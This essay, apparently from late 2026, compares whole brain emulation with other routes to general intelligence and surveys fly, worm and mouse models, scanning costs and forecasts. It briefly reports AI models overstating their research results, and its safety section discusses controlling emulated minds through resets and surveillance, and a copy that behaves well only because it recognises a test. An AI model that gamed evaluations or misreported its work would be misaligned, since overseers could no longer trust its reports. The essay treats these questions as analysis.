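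This was a consequence of the method as well as of limited time. Markram told The Innovator that a complete map of a brain is impossible, since brains keep changing and differ with species, age and disease. His solution was to map perhaps 1 percent and predict the other 99 percent from the way brains are organised. That is a sensible way to build a typical brain, but however well it worked, it would not produce Irena's memories or whatever else makes her different from other pianists, because nobody could predict those from the way brains are organised.

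So both projects tested the weaker hope that intelligence would emerge if a team put together enough measured parts, not the 2008 roadmap's plan to scan one brain completely and run the result. As George had expected, it didn't emerge. Defenders can reply that the computers were too slow for a fair test. Pipa and colleagues report that supercomputers typically need several minutes to simulate one second of a large brain network in cellular detail, which puts learning and development out of reach. If one second takes five minutes, simulating a mouse that needed a week to learn a maze would take almost six years, and a team that found a mistake would have to start again.

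Markram later said in National Geographic's *Will We Ever Simulate the Brain?* that people thought he wanted to build a "magical model" that would eventually speak, and that he was partly to blame. That assessment is fair. The two projects gave neuroscientists much useful data and software, but they also cast serious doubt on the confidence of 2009, since nobody had built a human brain when the ten years ended. Meanwhile, AI advanced so much that the Human Brain Project added AI research, which its original proposal had not mentioned.

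This record should worry people who want emulation for its own sake, but they have no other way to get what they want. People who only want general intelligence now have little reason to choose copying as the surer route. Because brains are intelligent, an accurate enough copy of one would be too, but Koene no longer expects that anyone can make such a copy without knowing a lot about how brains work.

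### Borrowing the brain's architecture

Markram now promotes a form of brain-inspired AI. He co-founded INAIT, a Swiss company that has raised an initial $65 million. He told The Innovator that today's AI captures knowledge without understanding it, because it learns correlations from data, while animals learn cause and effect by acting in the world. He said INAIT has "solved how the brain learns cause and effect". The company planned to sell forecasting software first, then decision-making software, and by early 2027 a system to control robots.

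The interview is promotional, and Markram cited no test results. His description of ordinary AI as a store of knowledge is hard to reconcile with AI systems that have proved new theorems, though proving theorems doesn't show that a robot could cope on the Moon. INAIT aims to use what Markram believes he has learned about how brains in general work, not to copy a particular person's brain.

George recommends a more cautious version of this. He would take a finding from neuroscience, work out what it might mean as a computation, and build a model that performs a real task. In one experiment he mentions, researchers presented a textured triangle on a textured background, and neurons in the visual system represented the triangle's edges first and then its surface. That order might help someone design a vision program. If the program works, it may explain what some layer of cells does and suggest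 a new experiment. At each stage, the model either does the task or fails, which gives George the test he thinks Blue Brain lacked.

The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative in Japan has been trying since 2015 to build artificial general intelligence modelled on the architecture of the entire brain. Yamakawa (2021), in *The whole brain architecture approach*, explains that the known methods of machine learning can be combined in too many ways for engineers to search them all, so they should search near the brain, which is one arrangement known to work. He accepts that simulating the brain's physical processes would probably produce human-like intelligence if scientists fully understood those processes. But they cannot yet observe a whole brain's activity in enough detail, and even if they could, it would be hard to tell which processes matter to thought.

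His approach therefore needs a level of detail between the whole brain and the single cell. A diagram of only large regions, such as the neocortex and the hippocampus, would give a programmer too little detail, while a model of the chemistry inside each neuron would be too complicated to design and require too much computation to run. The smallest unit in the initiative's diagrams is a group of neurons of the same type in the same place.

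The diagrams come in pairs. One shows which groups of neurons send signals to which others, and the other shows software components that could do the same job with the same connections. Yamakawa's example is the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. In the anatomical diagram, one group of neurons sends dopamine to another. In the software diagram, one component calculates the difference between the expected and actual reward, and sends this error to a component that estimates how good each action is. A programmer who knows almost no neuroscience could write both components.

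Scientists don't know how most brain regions work, so for each of these the initiative proposes a function and divides it into components whose connections fit the anatomy. Yamakawa calls the resulting diagrams hypothetical, and more than one can fit the same circuit. Programs written for different tasks may not work together, so the initiative plans to merge those that model the same region. It also wants to keep checking the software against what neuroscientists know, because programmers tend to drift away from the biology as they work.

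This approach avoids much of what makes emulation difficult, because nobody has to scan a whole brain at the resolution of single synapses, and a component that fails at its task can be replaced. But it gives up the guarantee, because a diagram that fits the anatomy may still have the wrong functions in its boxes. It could never produce a copy of Irena, because her basal ganglia have the same general layout as everyone else's. It also relies on research into how brains learn, which may help other people build AGI sooner. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* raises the same worry about emulation research.

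Pipa and colleagues found the Human Brain Project's work on brain-inspired AI scientifically good but fragmented, with little direct effect on the applications the project had foreseen. The argument from the size of the search is also weaker now than it was in 2021, because companies have since made AI far more capable by training large networks that look very little like a brain. Matthew Cobb, a historian of science, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". Quanta Magazine adds that ideas from biology could still make artificial networks more efficient and effective. That is a good reason to keep studying brains, but engineers no longer seem to need to follow the brain's layout to reach general intelligence.

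## How far each path has come

When Sandberg and Bostrom published their roadmap in 2008, the only animal with a complete connectome was a worm with about 300 neurons. Scientists have since mapped the whole nervous system of the adult fruit fly. According to IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* (2026), the map of a male fly published in *Cell* in September 2026 contains more than 166,000 neurons and took about ten years to make. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, which presents the same map, says a human brain cannot yet be mapped.

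A map is also only part of what an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into mapping a brain's structure, recording its activity and building a model from both. Mapping has advanced fastest, while researchers have barely started building models that learn as the original brain did.

### Scanning a brain

An electron microscope can show every synapse, but only in thin slices. Slices of a human brain cut 30 nanometres thick would cover about 40,000 square metres, and a team would have to photograph all of them in enough detail to follow the thinnest nerve fibres. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder estimates that one of today's best microscopes would need 80 years to image a mouse brain and 190,000 years to image a human brain. Finishing a human brain in five years would take 38,000 microscopes, and djbinder puts the cost at around $100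 billion.

Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead. Technicians soak it in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, and the gel swells until the tissue is 16 to 24 times its original width. An ordinary light microscope can then pick out the synapses. The most advanced version imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of brain in six and a half hours. At that speed, a human brain would take 900,000 microscope-years, longer than electron microscopy would need. Other light microscopes collect images 56 times as fast, but not sharply enough to trace every neuron. Nobody has built a system that combines that speed with the best tissue preparation, but djbinder calculates that one would cut the total to about 16,000 microscope-years and the cost to about $4 billion.

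Expansion microscopy also reveals some of the brain's chemistry. Different receptors look the same in an electron microscope's grey images, so researchers cannot tell from them how a synapse will respond to a signal. In expanded tissue, fluorescent antibodies can label four to six kinds of molecule at once, and up to about 20 if technicians stain the tissue repeatedly. Each extra round adds time and cost. In his Asimov Press essay, Max Schons warns that an accurate model might need hundreds of labels.

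After imaging, software does most of the work of tracing the neurons, but it sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together, and people have to find the mistakes. In a cubic millimetre of human cortex, about a millionth of a brain, experts spent more than three and a half hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's full-time work for about 150 million people. Zanichelli and colleagues report that only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in that sample have been fully checked.

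AI has improved this part of the work most. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for human checking. Google has since released a tracing program, PATHFINDER, that reduces the checking about eightyfold. The non-profit E11 Bio is working on the same problem by giving each neuron its own combination of proteins, which show up as a distinct colour. Schons thinks a team using these methods and expansion microscopy could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. The largest American programme aims only to scan a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a whole one by 2033.

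Schons estimates the cost of mapping a human brain by multiplying the cost for a mouse by 1,000, which gives about $100 billion for the first map and tens of billions for each one after that. His $100 billion figure is 25 times djbinder's lowest estimate, mainly because djbinder's depends on a microscope that doesn't exist yet, while Schons assumes today's equipment prices. Both estimates are far below the cost at present rates. Mapping a small animal's brain costs about $100 per neuron, and that would have to fall to one cent to map a human brain for $1 billion.

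Recording activity is harder, because the brain has to be alive. Researchers can now record about a million neurons in a mouse about 20 times a second. Measuring every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would require 17.2 trillion measurements each second. No team has recorded 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once while being able to tell them apart. The record for the worm is about half, partly because a crawling worm swings its head too quickly for software to keep track of the cells.

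Schons expects complete recordings to remain out of reach for any brain larger than a cubic millimetre. A typical implant might record 1,000 of Irena's 86 billion neurons. The team would have to infer how the rest behave from their shape, connections and chemistry, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google are collecting data that might help. They recorded 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish while it performed tasks, then scanned the same fish's brain. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

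### Why a model can react before it can learn

Suppose the team has a perfect scan of Irena's brain and builds a model from it. When a student plays a wrong note, signals cross the model within a fraction of a second. Neuroscientists have tested the equations for these signals for decades, and simple versions reproduce how real neurons fire. They still disagree about how much detail each simulated neuron needs, but they can settle that by building models of small animals and comparing them with the real ones.

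A person can remember something a week later only if her brain has changed. Some synapses become stronger or weaker over minutes and hours, and neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones over days and weeks. The rules for these changes depend on chemical reactions inside the cell, which genes are active, and the making of new proteins. Biologists have equations that fit how synapses respond to certain kinds of stimulation in the laboratory, but nobody knows whether the same equations hold for the irregular signals of ordinary life.

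Researchers can't watch particular synapses in a living brain for several days and record everything that happens to them, because the microscopes that show enough detail destroy the tissue. With those microscopes, they can photograph each synapse only once. They can measure neurons in a dish repeatedly, but those neurons may not behave as they would in a brain.

Small errors in the update rules might matter a lot. djbinder points out that antidepressants change how people process emotions, tranquillisers such as benzodiazepines make it harder to form memories, and changing a single building block of one enzyme measurably affects how people think. By contrast, many patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can still think and talk, which suggests that the fast reactions are robust. djbinder concludes that an emulation with slightly wrong update rules might resemble someone who had been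 taking a drug for years. Irena would still be recognisable, but her moods, personality and ability to learn would drift.

The contrast between fast and slow processes is less clear than this suggests. Benzodiazepines work by strengthening fast inhibitory signals, so their effects also show how much a small, brain-wide error in the fast equations could matter. The case for treating update rules as the harder problem depends more on how difficult they are to measure.

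To learn the rules for how neurons change, researchers would need many examples of how a neuron of a given type and state responds to given inputs. They could grow neurons, stimulate them and take them apart at set times. djbinder estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements researchers would need. They could also simulate the molecules in a synapse and infer the rules from the simulation, but with today's algorithms each measurement would cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as it would in the physical experiment.

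The field may have to do most of this work only once. If people differ mainly in their wiring, the rules a team learned from other people's neurons would largely work for Irena too. Her versions of the relevant proteins might still matter. A good enough molecular simulation could take those from her genes, while the experimental route might require new measurements on neurons from people with different genes.

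Until somebody finds the update rules, models of brains will be frozen emulations at best. djbinder expects a frozen emulation to behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but not longer.

### The worm and the fly

Mapping an animal's connectome doesn't guarantee that anyone can emulate the animal. Scientists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but nobody has yet emulated the worm completely. One reason is that signals also travel outside the synapses, through chemicals that drift between cells. Researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured the effect on the others, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often didn't follow the paths expected from the wiring.

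BAAIWorm, published in 2024, is the most advanced model of the worm. It includes 136 of the roughly 300 neurons, each divided into sections less than two thousandths of a millimetre long, with 14 kinds of the channels that carry electric current into and out of cells. The neurons control a simulated body with 96 muscles, and the body's movements change what the neurons sense. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does. But Zanichelli and colleagues explain that the builders could check only five of the neuron models against electrical recordings, and that they used a program to search for synapse values that reproduced recorded brain activity. The model's close match with that activity is therefore partly a result of how those values were chosen.

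BAAIWorm doesn't learn, although real worms can learn to like a smell that comes with food. It also doesn't copy any particular worm. Up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age, so even a worm has individual wiring to copy.

Most recent work on the fruit fly builds on the Berkeley model of 2024, which has 140,000 neurons and about 50 million connections. Every neuron follows the same rule. Incoming signals raise or lower its voltage, the voltage leaks away when the signals stop, and the neuron fires and resets if the voltage reaches a threshold. The connectome determines which neurons connect and how strongly, and software predicts from the microscope images whether each neuron excites or inhibits the others. Although the model includes so little biology, it predicted which neurons would drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the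 predictions. Its connections are also fixed, so it cannot learn.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, connected this model to a simulated body. The company's video shows the simulated fly walking towards food, stopping to clean dust off its antennae and then eating. Michael Andregg, the chief executive, announced that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly", and millions of people saw the claim.

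Eon Systems' own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more careful. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts what the body touches or tastes into activity in the matching sensory neurons and lets the signals spread through the brain model. It then reads a few neurons that normally carry commands to the body. If the neurons for turning are active, for example, the program makes the body turn. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The team chose many of the links between neurons and movements by hand. It also fed in activity from a model of the fly's visual system, but calls that activity "decorative" because it has little effect on the fly's behavior. Learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing.

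Neuroscientists objected mainly to the word "uploaded". In The Verge's article *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), Alexander Bates of Harvard Medical School said that the company had not explained its figure of 91 percent "behavior accuracy", and that "the fly does not fly". Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said the model was "not even close" to capturing the whole brain, because it lacked details such as neurotransmitters and the strength of connections. That is slightly unfair, since the model includes estimates of both, but the estimates come from images rather than from measurements in a working brain.

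A more serious objection is that the video can't show whether the brain model matters. An essay on LessWrong, *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, points out that the video would look much the same if the connectome were replaced by a short script telling the body to groom when it was dusty, feed when it touched sugar and otherwise walk forward. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) adds that even random signals could look like fly behaviour after passing through controllers that can already make the body walk. The foundation would judge an emulation by whether its internal activity matches a real fly's, and would call it an upload only if it carried a particular fly's memories or synaptic strengths.

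Andregg stood by his claim, but told The Verge that the model isn't a perfect replica and that uploading comes in levels. But if uploading comes in levels, the 2024 model would already have been a partial upload before Eon gave it a body.

A newer experiment answers part of the objection about the script. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, modelled 172,433 cells from the brain and nerve cord of one female fly. They kept every setting from the 2024 model and did no training. They put the model in the same kind of simulated body and had it search for 32 odour sources among obstacles. It reached 95 percent of them. When they shuffled the connections, so that each neuron kept the same number but had different partners, the simulated fly reached only 18 percent. When they replayed the original leg commands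 with the senses switched off, it reached 2 percent. The simulated fly's success therefore depended on the measured wiring, which Eon's video had not established.

The simulated fly could also learn. The researchers added a rule that weakened certain synapses in the mushroom body, a learning centre, when a dopamine signal accompanied an odour. Afterwards the fly turned away from an odour it had previously approached. But an odour activated 68 percent of the cells that identify odours, compared with 5 to 10 percent in real flies, and the activity continued after the odour had gone. To make the learning specific to one odour, the researchers had to reduce one class of synapses to 15 percent of its mapped strength, an adjustment that a connectome alone doesn't supply.

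The legs also still depend on a fixed rule that converts the firing of leg neurons into forward steps. Under that rule, stronger signals on one side turn the simulated fly away from that side, while a real fly turns towards it. Of 15 pathways whose effects biologists already knew, seven passed the researchers' tests without extra help.

### Mice and people

Nobody has a mouse connectome, so models of mouse brains, including Blue Brain's, have to fill in the wiring from samples. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a more recent model of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, which ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Its data came from the Allen Institute's catalogues of cell types and connections, so it represents a typical mouse.

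The Fudan simulation had as many neurons as a human brain, but far more of it was guesswork. It ran at 1/120th of natural speed, mainly because its thousands of processors had to keep waiting for messages from one another. The MRI scan behind its wiring was too coarse to capture anything the scanned researcher had learned.

In September 2026, a Chinese team simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a supercomputer in Shenzhen, about twice as many synapses as the Fudan team (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, *CerebroSim*, 2026). They also worked from MRI scans. To save memory, their program can recreate synapses from a formula when it needs them instead of storing them. This works because nobody measured the individual synapses. Irena's synapses depend on her forty years with the Schubert, and no formula would reproduce them, so an emulation of her would have to store them all.

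| Model | Neurons | Source of the wiring | Learning | Copies an individual? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm (2024) | 136 | Data from many worms | None | No |
| Berkeley fly (2024) | About 140,000 | One female fly's brain | None | Its wiring only |
| Eon's embodied fly (March 2026) | About 140,000 | The same fly's brain | None | Its wiring only |
| Minnick and colleagues (October 2026) | About 170,000 | One female fly's brain and nerve cord | One added rule | Its wiring only |
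| Fudan (2024) | 86 billion | Guessed from an MRI scan | None | No |

The fly models come closest to copying an individual, because each uses a map of one animal. But every simulated neuron has the same standard properties, and nobody has shown that any model retains something its fly had learned. A convincing test would teach a fly to avoid an odour, scan its brain, and check whether the emulation avoids the odour without further training.

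### AI in December 2026, and the forecasts

AI has moved much faster. In November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In papers dated 4 December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December post by djbinder, who also wrote the memo on emulation, 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. AI agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

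AI models are weaker at inventing new research methods. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported a test in which models tried to devise an AI training method as good as one that people had recently found. The models had thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not been exposed to the human method, achieved 15 percent and 2 percent of its improvement, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method. So by some definitions AGI has not arrived, though AI now does a good deal of work that people expected only from AGI. The most advanced brain emulation is of a fly, and it can follow a smell.

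Most people who compared the two paths earlier expected AI to arrive first. An estimate attributed to a 2011 workshop gave brain-inspired AI an 85 percent chance of arriving before whole brain emulation, though the AI systems that have since moved ahead of emulation owe much less to neuroscience. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, later estimated that human emulation was as likely to arrive before 2064 as after.

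Schons is now somewhat more optimistic. He thinks an accurate emulation of a fly or a young fish could arrive in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic and says that costs could be ten times as high, the mouse emulation could take ten years longer, and the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer, possibly into the 2090s. The human budget also depends on scanning getting cheaper, since at today's equipment prices he expects mapping the brain alone to cost about $100 billion.

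His forecast is for a generic human brain, so we can't use it to predict when anyone could copy Irena. djbinder thinks the forecast also describes a frozen emulation, although Schons says any viable emulation must include changes in wiring. Eon's plan to emulate a mouse brain within two years is much harder to believe, because nobody is likely to have mapped one by then.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts from prediction markets and models based on computing power fall in the 2030s, and that some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. In the largest survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. But that survey was done in 2023, so it couldn't reflect what AI did in 2026, and its median was already 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey.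 Emulation would have a reasonable chance of arriving first only if AI stalled for decades or emulation suddenly received funding on the scale of AI's.

### How long emulation would take after AGI

If AGI comes first, it might help people to build emulations very quickly. djbinder argues that even a superintelligence would probably need about a year or more, because much of the remaining work is physical and has to happen in order:

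1. **Learn the update rules.** Neurons grown in a laboratory take at least several months to mature before anyone can use them to measure how they change.
2. **Test the method on mice.** The team has to scan a mouse, build the emulation, compare it with real mice and correct the mistakes. If each attempt takes two months, a few attempts take most of a year.
3. **Prepare the human brain.** Fixing, slicing, expanding and staining the tissue takes several weeks, however many robots do the work, because the chemicals need time to act.
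4. **Photograph it.** With expansion microscopy, a one-year scan would need about 16,000 fast microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. A three-month scan would need four times as many of both.
5. **Build and check the emulation.** AI could trace the neurons almost for free, but the team would still need to find out whether the result behaved properly over days and weeks.

The order matters because scanning destroys the brain. If the team scanned Irena first and then learned from the mice that it should have labelled another molecule, it could not redo the scan. djbinder thinks the whole process might take about six months if simulations replaced most of the experiments, everything worked the first time and the team spent around $10 billion on equipment. More than a year seems more realistic to him.

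Some of this time could be saved. A team willing to risk wasting donated brains could scan several while the mouse tests were still going on, hoping it had chosen the right labels. Work could also begin before AGI arrives, which would shorten the delay afterward. AI is already making neuron tracing much cheaper, and with several years of increasingly capable AI, scientists might finish the mouse work early.

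A superintelligence might also find a better way to scan. djbinder doubts it, because the scanner has to extract several petabytes of information from 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue, with details as small as 15 nanometres. MRI signals become too weak at that scale, and light scatters before it gets deep into the brain. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will scan Irena while she is alive, but weaker reasons to expect that slicing a dead brain will always be this slow. djbinder also admits to not trying very hard to think of alternatives. After what AI did to mathematics in 2026, it would be rash to assume that a superintelligence won't find one.

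But the estimate assumes that AGI soon becomes superintelligence and that somebody gives emulation priority. An AGI that was only as good as human scientists would make ordinary mistakes, and Schons points out that brain emulation has dozens of steps that depend on one another. If the update rules required a hundred million measurements, learning them could take longer than the scan. The thousands of fast microscopes also don't exist, and the factories that could make their parts would have other customers. A careful team might want to emulate a monkey before a person.

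The final checks would be especially hard to speed up. To find out whether an emulated mouse learns normally over six months, researchers need data on how real mice learn over six months, and faster computers can't shorten the time it takes to collect that data. They also can't observe how the original mouse would have developed, because they killed it to make the scan. They could teach it a maze beforehand and test whether the emulation remembers the way, but they could judge its later development only by comparing it with other mice. Irena's students could tell the team whether her emulation still played like her on the first day. If its playing had changed a year later, nobody would know whether the model was wrong or whether she would have changed her mind about the Schubert too.

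## Whether an emulated person would be a safer general intelligence

Most people who want emulation to come first want it for safety. In May 2024, about sixty researchers, entrepreneurs and funders met in Berkeley to discuss whether it could arrive soon enough to help. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, calls emulation a promising route to "human-aligned software intelligence". The argument behind this hope has four premises:

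1. An accurate emulation has the original person's values from the moment it starts running.
2. People can predict what it will do from what the original person did.
3. A project could copy trustworthy people, run them fast and have them work out how to align a more powerful AI.
4. Nobody can give a designed AI good values as reliably as copying a good person would.

If all four are true, the world would be safer if its first general intelligence were an emulated person.

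### Salamon and Shulman's proposal

Salamon gives the fullest version of this argument in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman. Salamon expects AGI to change the world very fast because people can copy it, speed it up and have it work on its own design. A smarter agent can rearrange the world more thoroughly to suit its goals, and most rearrangements on that scale would kill us. Values differ starkly even between animal species, and those of machines could vary far more. Salamon therefore compares designing a safe AGI to threading a needle.

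An emulation is a "relatively known quantity" compared with an artificial general intelligence. It has human values, and it may care whether the rest of us stay alive. Salamon admitted that this has a downside, and showed a picture of marching soldiers.

She doesn't expect a world of emulations to last. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster, so their world ends with either AGI or a permanent halt to research. A dictator with loyal copies, a takeover by the copies of one person, or competition that eliminated human values could destabilize it sooner.

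But Salamon thinks the present situation is also unstable. She expects it to end in totalitarianism, human extinction, an uncontrolled intelligence explosion or a controlled one. The important question is therefore whether a period of emulation would improve our chances of a good ending, and she thinks it probably would.

One of her main reasons concerns arms races, in which developers who fear losing have an incentive to neglect safety. Suppose the leading project is four years ahead, as the United States was with the nuclear bomb, and it develops emulation first. If its emulated researchers run at 1,000 times human speed, those four years give them 4,000 years to design safety measures.

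This requires very fast emulations. At the likely limit of about five times human speed, the four years would give the team only 20 years of thinking time, and the price of running trusted copies would keep the team small. Fast thinking also doesn't speed up experiments. If training an experimental AI takes three months, a project can do only 16 such experiments one after another in four years. Researchers running at 1,000 times human speed would wait 250 years of their own time for each result.

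Salamon sees an advantage in emulated researchers running so fast that computers seem slow to them. She cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's joke, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Emulations would speed up whenever computers did, so the law would no longer apply to them. If an experimental AI did something alarming for one second, a researcher running at 1,000 times human speed would have about 17 subjective minutes to notice and react, compared with five seconds at five times human speed.

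The proposal also relies on controlling the emulated person. A project could start the same person repeatedly, test him each time, and give each copy a narrow role in a larger system. Salamon compares this to the Panopticon, a prison designed for constant surveillance, and accepts that moral objections might rule out such control. She expects some benefits even without it, because potentially immortal people who had already lived through one radical change in technology might take long-term risks more seriously than we do.

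Shulman describes how two countries that distrust each other could use controlled copies to enforce a treaty. Each country would contribute copies of people it trusts to joint inspection teams. The teams would run inside open-source software that protects them from tampering, and all their members would see the same sensor data. They could send only short, public messages, so that nobody could hide a code in them. They would also return regularly to a saved state, which would erase any military secrets they had learned, as can't be done with human inspectors.

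But copies that don't mind deletion could also make war more attractive. Shulman imagines a country that can destroy its rival in a first strike but will lose 90 percent of its own population in the retaliation. Ordinary people would each face a 90 percent chance of death, but a population of self-sacrificing copies might regard the loss as routine and replace its members on hardware captured from the enemy. Shulman concludes that such groups would make it easier for a single power to control the world, which would make permanent tyranny more likely and ruinous competition less likely.

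### An almost accurate person

All this assumes that the copies have the same character as the people they came from. Suppose a team copies Tomasz Wilk because his colleagues trust him. It gets the wiring right but makes a mistake about how his neurons respond to some hormone. The emulated Wilk might then behave as if he were permanently drunk or mentally ill. The mistake might even cause a condition that no psychiatrist has seen, because it can't occur in a living brain.

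Many errors would be less serious. Millions of people alter their brain chemistry with antidepressants and are as decent as before. But a team would find it harder to check Wilk's character than his ability. Everyone would know within a day if the copy couldn't do mathematics, but he might still prove theorems as well as before if he had lost some of his pity for strangers or become slightly too sure of his own judgement. People might not notice such a change until he had the power to act on it.

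There are also far more ways for a brain model to be intelligent than for it to be intelligent in the way Wilk is. A project is therefore likely to produce a capable model before a trustworthy one, and other people could use the project's unfinished work to cause harm.

Errors in the update rules would also grow with time. Suppose Wilk's copy stays close to his old character for 30 days of its own time. At five times human speed, it would reach that limit in six calendar days. A team could delete each copy before then and start a fresh one, as Shulman suggests. That would work well for checking proofs but less well for alignment research, because Wilk is a number theorist and might need years to learn the subject.

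If a team can't measure one of the rules by which the brain works, it may put a trainable component in its place and use machine learning to adjust it until the emulation works. If the team trained the component to match recordings of living neurons, it might come close to the human rule. But if the team trained it to make the emulation learn quickly, it would contain some rule that does so, and there are probably many besides the one in Wilk's brain. The emulation might pass for Wilk for 30 seconds and then slowly diverge from him, as it drew lessons from its experience that he would not have drawn.

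The more of the emulation that comes from this kind of training, the less Wilk's trustworthiness is a reason to trust it. The trained part would in effect be a designed AI, which the team would have to align. Minnick and colleagues have already done something similar on a small scale, when they had to weaken some of their simulated fly's synapses before it could learn to avoid one particular odour. That was reasonable for a fly, but a similar adjustment to a person might affect his conscience.

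### Good people in strange circumstances

Even if the copy were perfect, Wilk's past would be a limited guide to its future. People trust him because of how he has behaved as a number theorist with a human body, who gets tired, needs other people's help and can go to prison. He has never been able to make a thousand copies of himself or change what he wants. Neither we nor Wilk know what he would do with those powers.

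The emulated person would also be lonely. At 1,000 times human speed, an hour's conversation with his sister would take six weeks of his time. He could slow down to talk to her, but he would then fall behind any copies that didn't. So running fast enough to be useful would separate him from the people who had kept him sensible.

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, expect any emulation to become superintelligent. They think an immortal one would probably turn malicious eventually, but don't explain why this is probable. They also assume that the emulation would have a perfect memory, which a faithful copy of a person would not. But even a small risk adds up over a long life. If Wilk's copy had a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning against humanity in each year of its own time, it would have a 98 percent chance of doing so over the 4,000 years in Salamon's example.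 The risk might fall as the copy grew wiser, or rise as it grew more isolated. Regular resets would stop any copy from living that long, but each new copy would then have to learn from notes what the earlier ones had discovered.

Letting an emulated person edit his own mind would add to the risk. Salamon warns that edited brains "can become inhuman fast". Some people hope to improve a trusted person step by step until he becomes an aligned superintelligence, which would require editing. Making someone far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived would be a much larger intervention than giving him a drug that changes his mood.

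A careful Wilk would make small changes and ask unedited copies of himself to check each one. If each change still had a 1 percent chance of damaging his values in a way the copies missed, the chance that his values were undamaged after 100 changes would be about 37 percent. The copies would also find him harder to judge as he became more intelligent than they were, which is the same problem people have with designed AI.

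Testing could remove some of these doubts. Shulman proposes testing saved copies, including in staged situations, while researchers watch the emulation software directly. No copy would remember an earlier test. But an emulated mathematician who suddenly had the chance to seize a supercomputer might well suspect a trick, and his good behaviour would then show only that he could recognise a test.

### Whom to copy first

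A project could reduce these risks by choosing the right person. Feygin and colleagues compare the choice to deciding what sort of god we would like to have, and they would not leave it to a popular vote. They look to earlier projects instead. NASA gave its early astronauts about 570 hours of classes. A long training period for emulation candidates would let the project get to know them and give them time to withdraw. The Human Genome Project didn't let its laboratory staff donate DNA, because they might have felt pressured to. Feygin and colleagues would exclude an emulation project's staff and their families for the same reason. They suggest an age range of 21 to 65.

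The ideal candidate would be a competent researcher who had been happy for a long time, disliked conflict and valued close relationships. Psychologists have a standard list of ten kinds of human values. Of these, Feygin and colleagues favour benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). They also favour achievement, self-direction and a liking for new challenges, because these are linked to life satisfaction. They would avoid people who care a great deal about power or tradition.

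Some of these qualities could cause trouble. Someone who dislikes conflict might not refuse a bad order from whoever owned the computers. The age range is also hard to combine with a scan that destroys the brain. A healthy 45-year-old would have to die for the project, so the realistic candidates are people already dying and people willing to give up their lives. Choosing from the second group would conflict with Feygin and colleagues' wish to exclude anyone whose behaviour is far from normal, because volunteering to die in order to become a computer program is not normal behaviour.

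The choice of whom to emulate might also not matter for long if, as Shulman expects, competition favours copies that accept deletion. A team might choose Irena for her kindness, but if other projects could copy anyone they liked, most emulations might be copies of somebody else a few years later. Careful selection would have a lasting effect only if the first emulations could restrain the later ones, which would give a few people a great deal of power.

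A team could instead emulate many different people. It would then rely less on its judgement of any one person, and the copies could keep watch on one another. Human societies can depend on something like this because no person is so much more intelligent than everyone else that the others can't resist. The arrangement would last until one group of copies got far ahead of the rest.

### Slow computers and stolen ones

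Even a kind and sensible emulation would be dangerous if thieves could copy it. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) examine whether the technology could be catastrophic and what governments could do about it. They conclude that the risk probably depends on the order in which the research happens.

They think that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. If the world had enough computers for only ten emulations when the method appeared, people would have time to adjust while factories built more, but if it had enough for ten billion, there might be ten billion emulations almost at once. Salamon has the same worry about AGI. Computers have improved a great deal since 2014, so some of this advantage is gone. But emulations would still spread slowly at first, because each one would need so many chips.

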